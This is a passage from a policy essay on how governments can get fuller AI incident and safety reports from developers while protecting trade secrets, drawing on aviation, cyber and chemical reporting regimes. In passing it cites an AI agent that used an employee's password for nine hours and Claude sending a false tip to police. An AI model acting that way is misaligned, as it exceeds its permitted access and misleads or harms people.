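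NASA has received about two million reports since then, and recently around 100,000 a year. These numbers suggest that pilots trust the system, but it is unclear from them how much of the growth came from the protection. Air traffic has increased, online forms have made reporting easier, and airlines now pass on reports from their own programs. Pilots who know that radar recorded their mistake also have a selfish reason to file, because the report protects their license. The FAA learns little new from such reports.

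A better measure of candor is how many reports describe events that the regulator could not have learned about from anyone else. Airlines and the FAA call these sole-source reports and look for them in the reporting programs they run with the unions. American Airlines' program lapsed in 2008 after the airline and its pilots' union could not agree on how far the airline could discipline pilots who reported. The pilots evidently thought the program was not worth keeping without firm protection from discipline.

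Frank reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that voluntary reports going back to 2011 indicated at least one collision alert a month involving a helicopter near the airport, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

The aviation system also protects individuals, and a pilot who reports turning at the wrong altitude isn't revealing a trade secret. It is a closer precedent for protecting engineers who report on their employers' AI models than for protecting the companies themselves.

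### Hacked companies

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tried something similar for companies. Sharing is voluntary under the Act, and a company that shares technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hacker's server, is protected from lawsuits over the sharing and from public-records requests. The government also may not use what the company shared to regulate its lawful activities.

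In mid-2018, about 190 companies and other non-federal organizations were receiving data from the government's automated sharing system, but only six were contributing any. Organizations could easily receive the data without contributing, and the legal protection did not change that. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of indicators in the system fell by 93 percent. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general attributed much of the fall to one federal agency that had stopped sharing. The protections were the same throughout, so the counts are almost no help in judging whether they work.

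From July 2022 until January 2023, the FBI had secret access to the computers of Hive, a gang that locked companies' files and demanded ransoms. Agents compared the gang's list of victims with the reports law enforcement had received and found that only about 20 percent of the victims had reported the attack. No comparable figure exists for most kinds of incident, because investigators seldom have the attackers' records.

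Mandatory reports can understate a threat if the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. American power companies had to report cyberattacks that compromised or disrupted important grid functions, and they reported none in 2015 or 2016. In 2016, a Homeland Security team responded to 59 incidents at energy companies. That figure is not directly comparable, because it includes oil and gas companies and less serious attacks. But the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the grid, concluded that the power companies' reports might understate the threat, and in 2018 it ordered a broader definition that included attempted attacks.

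Under the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, companies in sectors such as energy, water and finance will have to report a serious cyberattack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Regulators may not punish a company on the basis of the report alone, and plaintiffs may not use the report as evidence. A company loses these protections if it does not report and the government has to subpoena the information, which the government may then pass to regulators and prosecutors.

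The reporting duty depends on a final rule from CISA, the agency whose chemical-security system hackers entered in 2024. Its April 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organizations. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. There is no public record yet of how companies report under the law. The 2015 protections have stayed in force only through short extensions.

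### Which features went with better reports?

Companies made fewer secrecy claims when they had to prove secrecy. The best evidence is that claims rose after EPA dropped its proof requirement, because the industry and the form stayed the same. Even with the requirement in force, 70 percent of notices hid the chemical's identity. Requiring proof deters more claims when someone reads the proof, and EPA's recent decisions show that many companies still make claims they cannot support. These measures affect what the public can see, but there is no evidence that they changed how much companies told EPA.

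Standard fields helped most when companies could not redact them. A researcher can match a Tesla report with a news story because the law requires a city and a time, but a redacted narrative is useless to the public. Fixed fields also make it obvious when a company has left something blank. They are worse at capturing unexpected events. Few designers of a crash form in 2021 would have thought to include a box for a remote operator driving into a fence, and the public learned that this had happened only from the narratives.

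Separating reports from punishment is most strongly associated with regulators learning things they would not otherwise have known. Chemical companies handed over thousands of old studies once EPA had limited the penalties, though it still charged some. Pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA for half a century, though its system gives no immunity for crimes or accidents. The 2015 cyber law also offered protection, but companies had no duty to share information and little to gain from doing so, and few did.

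None of the four features makes a company look for its own failures, as Ford's late reports show.

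## Which rules would get fuller reports without exposing secrets?

A company deciding how much to report weighs the risk that a full report will expose a secret against the risk that officials will catch and punish an omission. Governments can change either risk. Ten rules that have been tried or proposed affect different parts of this comparison.

| Rule | What it changes for the company |
|---|---|
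| Public-records exemption | Lowers the chance of exposure through a lawful release |
| Collecting less | Removes the loss for items officials never receive |
| Secure portals, or inspection on company premises | Lowers the chance of exposure through theft or error |
| Limits on job moves | Lowers the chance that an official or evaluator takes a secret to a rival |
| Proof and expiry of secrecy claims | Raises the chance of exposure for weak claims and old secrets |
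| Official power to contest redactions | Raises the chance that officials catch an unjustified omission |
| Public-interest override | Makes exposure nearly certain for some items |
| Independent auditors | Raise the chance of catching an omission, but add people who could leak |
| Anonymized public summaries | Slightly raise the chances of both exposure and detection |
| Larger penalties | Raise the cost of getting caught |

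Several of these rules appear in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The July text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive developers' reports. Trahan has since revised the bill, and some of the July terms may not survive.

### Closing the file to the public

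A law can exempt the reports from public-records requests, as California's and New York's do for incident reports and internal-use summaries. An exemption protects only against lawful releases. Suppose lawful releases account for a third of the 1 percent risk that a report exposes the $500 million training method in the earlier example. An exemption would then cut the expected cost of full reporting from $5 million to about $3.3 million. The developer would still leave the method out, because it expects to lose only $100,000 by doing so.

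The reporting section of the July text contains no such exemption, and Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention one. The bill requires the Under Secretary to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but if a journalist requested a report, the developer would have to rely on FOIA's general protection for business information. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries, and each copy would come under that state's records law.

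An exemption for the whole document also hides facts with no commercial value. It would keep Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police secret, just as it would a training method. Officials could avoid this by listing in advance the fields they will publish, as the highway safety agency does for crash reports.

### Asking for less

A secret left out of a report can't be stolen from the agency that receives it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest that an incident report describe the hazardous use of a model and leave out its architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Officials could use such a report to warn other developers, but they would still need the testing method to judge a model's score on a hacking test.

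The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, wants governments to collect fewer reports. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad definitions of an incident would make serious events harder to spot among trivial ones. The Forum would leave most near-misses to voluntary sharing, and warns that if sharing information voluntarily triggers a legal duty to report, companies will "rationally limit what they share".

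The Forum's members have shared safety information under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats to them and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports concrete improvements but gives no figures. Members tell competitors some things that they hesitate to put in a government file, which suggests that they fear regulators and lawsuits as well as rivals. But they may also share more readily under the agreement because they choose what to share and get information in return.

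Under the Forum's approach, other developers might hear about the agent that used an employee's password for nine hours without the government hearing about it. The July bill would require developers to report any loss of control of a model and any unauthorized access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt, and would let the Under Secretary add questions by regulation.

The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. The bill would give a developer 72 hours after it learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. That is short, but the first report would need only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything the Under Secretary added. The developer could amend it later. Because the 72 hours would begin at reasonable belief, it would also be harder to delay a report by taking a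 long time to decide whether the event counts.

### Reading secrets without taking them away

The software trade group SIIA proposed a secure portal during the debate over the 2023 order. A portal protects a report on its way to the agency but leaves a copy there. Officials could instead read the most valuable parts at the company. Under the July bill, a developer could require private auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy, remove or take notes on anything. Banks' trade groups asked for similar limits on examiners after hackers read the email of the OCC, a bank supervisor.

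This protects against lawful release as well as theft, since FOIA generally does not cover a document that an agency never obtained. However, officials cannot reread the document a year later, and the company could change it in the meantime. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, would reveal any change, because altering even one letter produces a different code. The agency could keep the code and check it against the document on its next visit without holding any of the text.

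Inspection needs skilled staff. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a dedicated team modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for years would learn a lot, but they might also start to adopt the company's point of view.

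### When an examiner changes jobs

Companies and their evaluators have discussed a ban on evaluators working inside two laboratories at the same time. That ban would not cover an evaluator who joins a competitor six months later, but a waiting period could. The waiting period would not need to be long, because many AI secrets lose their value within a year or two.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes limits on job moves between examiners and "the developers they examine". That wording suits preventing favoritism better than protecting secrets. An official who had examined only Anthropic could apparently still take a job at OpenAI, the move Anthropic would fear most.

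The blueprint would also rotate examiners so that they do not grow too close to one company, but rotation exposes the company's secrets to more people. If a team of four examiners is replaced every two years, 12 people will have learned the company's methods after six years.

Any waiting period will deter some of the few people qualified to do the work. An agency could pay them while they wait. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so a waiting period for private evaluators would probably require a statute.

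### Making companies defend their secrets

Officials can require companies to prove their secrecy claims and end the protection after a set time, as the 2016 reform of US chemical law did. Its ten-year limit is much too long for most AI information. The amount of computing power a developer used might deserve two years' protection, and a training method perhaps five, with a chance to renew.

The July bill requires developers to justify each redaction and lets the Under Secretary set standards for the justifications. Its redaction rules set no time limit on confidentiality claims, and neither does California's law. California also lets developers delete the redacted text after five years, when rivals are least likely to care about it.

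Requiring companies to prove their secrecy claims, and having those claims expire, mostly helps readers of the reports rather than the companies. These rules should not affect how a company reports a valuable secret, as long as it trusts officials to recognize one.

Hattingh proposes letting the state contest redactions. The developer would send the state's attorney general the passages it wanted to remove, with its reasons. The attorney general could check them against the legal standard and, if dissatisfied, would have to hear the developer and let it suggest another way to inform the public. The developer would publish the revised document. Reviews could be optional or compulsory, and an independent body could carry them out. Under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, members of the public can petition officials to challenge a secrecy claim.

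If the developer with the improved hacking test redacted its whole method, it might agree after a hearing to publish that it gave the model tools and let it keep notes, but not which tools. Readers would learn that the test was serious without criminals learning much.

The process creates a new risk because the attorney general's office would hold every developer's most sensitive passages in one place. The July bill would create the same risk at the federal level by requiring developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Its reporting section does not expressly let the Under Secretary order a passage restored, though regulations might add that power. Officials could reduce the risk by reading disputed passages at the company.

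### Should public safety override a trade secret?

Hattingh's other amendment would stop a company from redacting even a real trade secret if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. Companies could still redact information to protect public safety or national security, so the exact recipe for the hacking test would probably stay secret because criminals could use it. The amendment would have more effect on information such as how much of a company's internal AI use its monitoring covers, as long as the weak points stayed hidden.

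Hattingh points to existing laws of this kind. A California statute excludes some health and safety data from trade-secret protection, and Pennsylvania can require disclosure about storage tanks where public health or the environment is at stake.

He also argues that the burden would be light, because developers could still decide what to put in their safety frameworks and how to word it. That freedom is also the proposal's main weakness. An override makes it almost certain that the information it covers will be exposed. If publishing a method would cost a developer $500 million, a $1 million fine would not persuade it to describe the method in a document it might have to publish in full. It could write a vaguer framework or discuss the details without writing them down. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety-test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

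California's training-data law has no exception for trade secrets, but it produced only vague summaries. European drug companies submit full trial reports even though these may become public, because the regulator specifies the contents and can refuse the drug. Requiring companies to disclose trade secrets is therefore likely to produce fuller reports only where the law also sets minimum contents and someone checks the reports against the underlying records. Otherwise, reports could have fewer redactions but contain less information.

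### Auditors who can read everything

Auditors can read confidential material and report whether it supports the company's claims. The July bill would require a yearly audit of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess their safety practices at least every six months. The verifier would have to describe any limits on its access, which METR negotiated the right to do at Anthropic.

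The bill seems to contradict itself on how much of the yearly audit officials would see. One clause gives them the audit report with the developer's redactions. Another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes under that section. If the first clause prevailed, a private auditor would know more than the regulator.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft of the bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the July version, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that he wants a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world results. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate in September that audits must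 be mandatory and independent.

Part of the dispute is over who should choose the auditor. A developer that hires and pays its auditor can drop a strict one. The July bill forbids payment that depends on the result and bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with government examiners, because it thinks no healthy market for verifiers exists yet. If one developed, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Developers would pay through a fund run by the regulator, which would cap the share of a verifier's income that came from any one developer. Using two verifiers raises the chance of catching an omission, but it also doubles the number of firms that know the developer's secrets.

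### Publishing totals

Regulators can publish combined figures without naming companies. The July bill would require a yearly report on incidents, starting by January 1, 2028, that leaves out trade secrets and names. Kolt and colleagues note that the tests a developer ran can identify it even when its name is removed. They would anonymize reports only for other developers and outside experts, not for government agencies that can keep them secure.

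Officials could avoid much of this problem by publishing counts of late reports, reports that needed follow-up questions, and redactions that reviewers rejected. These counts would show how well companies report without revealing their methods. Even the total number of incidents can expose an omission. If the government reported no loss-of-control incidents in a year when journalists had documented two, Congress would know to ask why.

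### Punishing omissions, not admissions

The July bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. At that maximum, an omission would reach the $50 million fine needed in the earlier example after 50 days, if a court treated it as a continuing violation.

But the bill's ban on false statements in that section covers only the reports that developers publish with new models, not incident reports or internal-use summaries, which outsiders cannot check. The general federal law against lying to an agency would still apply, though prosecutors would have to prove that the lie was deliberate.

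Heavy penalties can also make companies afraid to admit anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes penalties for knowingly false statements and failure to keep required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. Its proposal would also protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith. The penalty for missing records would discourage companies from writing less down.

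The blueprint would not shield developers from lawsuits over the event itself. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbors for what developers report. These would reduce the legal risk of reporting candidly, but people the company had harmed might lose a claim. The 2022 cyber-incident law compromises by keeping the report out of evidence but allowing suits based on other evidence.

Requiring approval before release would give officials the stronger threat that drug regulators already have. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require it for advanced models, according to Transformer (December 2026). If a month's delay cost a developer $300 million, a 10 percent chance of that delay would create an expected loss of $30 million, six times the expected cost of reporting the training method in full. But officials would have to judge every advanced model quickly and well, and their mistakes would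 delay good products too.

The administration has also used warnings. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that President Trump's AI task force told laboratories in October to report incidents, warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Such a warning affects reports only if companies expect consequences for not reporting.

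### Different readers, different details

Most of these rules are written for a single report that is either public or confidential. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues set out an approach for frontier AI called differential disclosure, in which a developer gives different readers different parts of the information. Details of training and planned uses would go only to government. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own. Even within government, a developer might tell only certain agencies about dangerous abilities.

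It can be hard to decide which category a fact belongs to. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making models behave safely is both a safeguard and a commercial asset. In their example for biological risks, other developers would receive details of the extra training and the tools that testers gave a model. If the same rule applied to the improved hacking test, rivals would receive the method the developer most wanted to protect.

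The Forum's agreement resembles the part of this plan that concerns other developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation developed the government part for one subject, how far AI has automated a company's own research. Developers would have to file every quarter and within four business days of a major change, disclosing the share of computing power they devoted to autonomous AI work and how much of that work humans checked. The government would publish combined findings. Only the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight would need a public summary, because the group considers it less commercially sensitive. The timetable copies the SEC's quarterly and event reports, but the filings would be confidential, unlike the investor disclosures that Strauss and colleagues want. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that in October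 the group was still pressing companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

These plans divide information by category, so a company knows before filing who will see what. The July bill lets each developer decide what the public sees but gives officials the full text. That works better for facts that fit no category, but it gives companies more room to claim too much as confidential.

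### One hacking test, three readers

The developer whose improved test raised a model's success rate from 15 to 60 percent could file a report in three parts. Suppose its safety framework promises stronger safeguards once a model succeeds in half its attempts.

| Information | Public | Regulator's file | Inspector at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Above the 50 percent threshold | 15 percent, then 60 percent, with 200 attempts each | Record of every attempt |
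| Help given to the model | Tools, notes and extra training | How much each kind of help added | The tools, code and training examples |
| Effort | 200 to 500 staff hours | Exact hours and spending | Work logs |
| Software flaws found | Number, after repair | Products affected | Working attack code |
| Full report | Its fingerprint | Its fingerprint | The text itself |

Readers of the public version can check whether the company introduced the safeguards it had promised. They can also compare reports over time. If the next model scores far lower after only 20 hours of work, they have reason to suspect a weak test, though they cannot tell whether the score is accurate.

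An official with the file can judge how much weight the score deserves. A model that succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts might have a true success rate anywhere between about 40 and 80 percent. With 120 successes in 200 attempts, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. A rival would learn almost nothing from the number of attempts, so there is little reason to withhold it. The official can also see that another company, which reports a 20 percent success rate for a similar model, tested that model without tools. But the official can't tell from the file whether the developer left some attempts out.

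An inspector can find out whether a developer has left test attempts out of its records. Suppose the developer ran 200 attempts with the improved test and dropped 50 of them from the records. If the inspector picks ten attempts at random from the computing cluster's own log and looks for each one in the records, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one will be missing. The inspector can also rerun part of the test but cannot take the method away, so nobody can compare two companies' methods.

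Dividing the report between the regulator's file and on-site inspection lowers the fine needed to encourage full reporting. Suppose the exact method is worth $500 million and the description in the file is worth $20 million. A 1 percent chance that the file leaks gives an expected loss of $200,000. A 0.05 percent chance that the inspector exposes the method adds $250,000, for a total of $450,000. If inspectors visit one company in four and catch 95 percent of omissions there, they detect about 24 percent of omissions overall. A fine of about $1.9 million would then make full reporting cheaper than omission. If the file held the whole method and officials caught one omission in ten, the fine would have to be $50 million.

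These figures are invented, and the result depends on the description being worth much less than the method. But in Hattingh's example, a rival could copy the test after hearing the basic idea. Even "tools, notes and extra training" might then reveal too much, and the regulator's file would need to be vaguer.

None of the three readers can check a test that the developer never ran. The July bill would let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which could include a list of abilities that every developer must test for.
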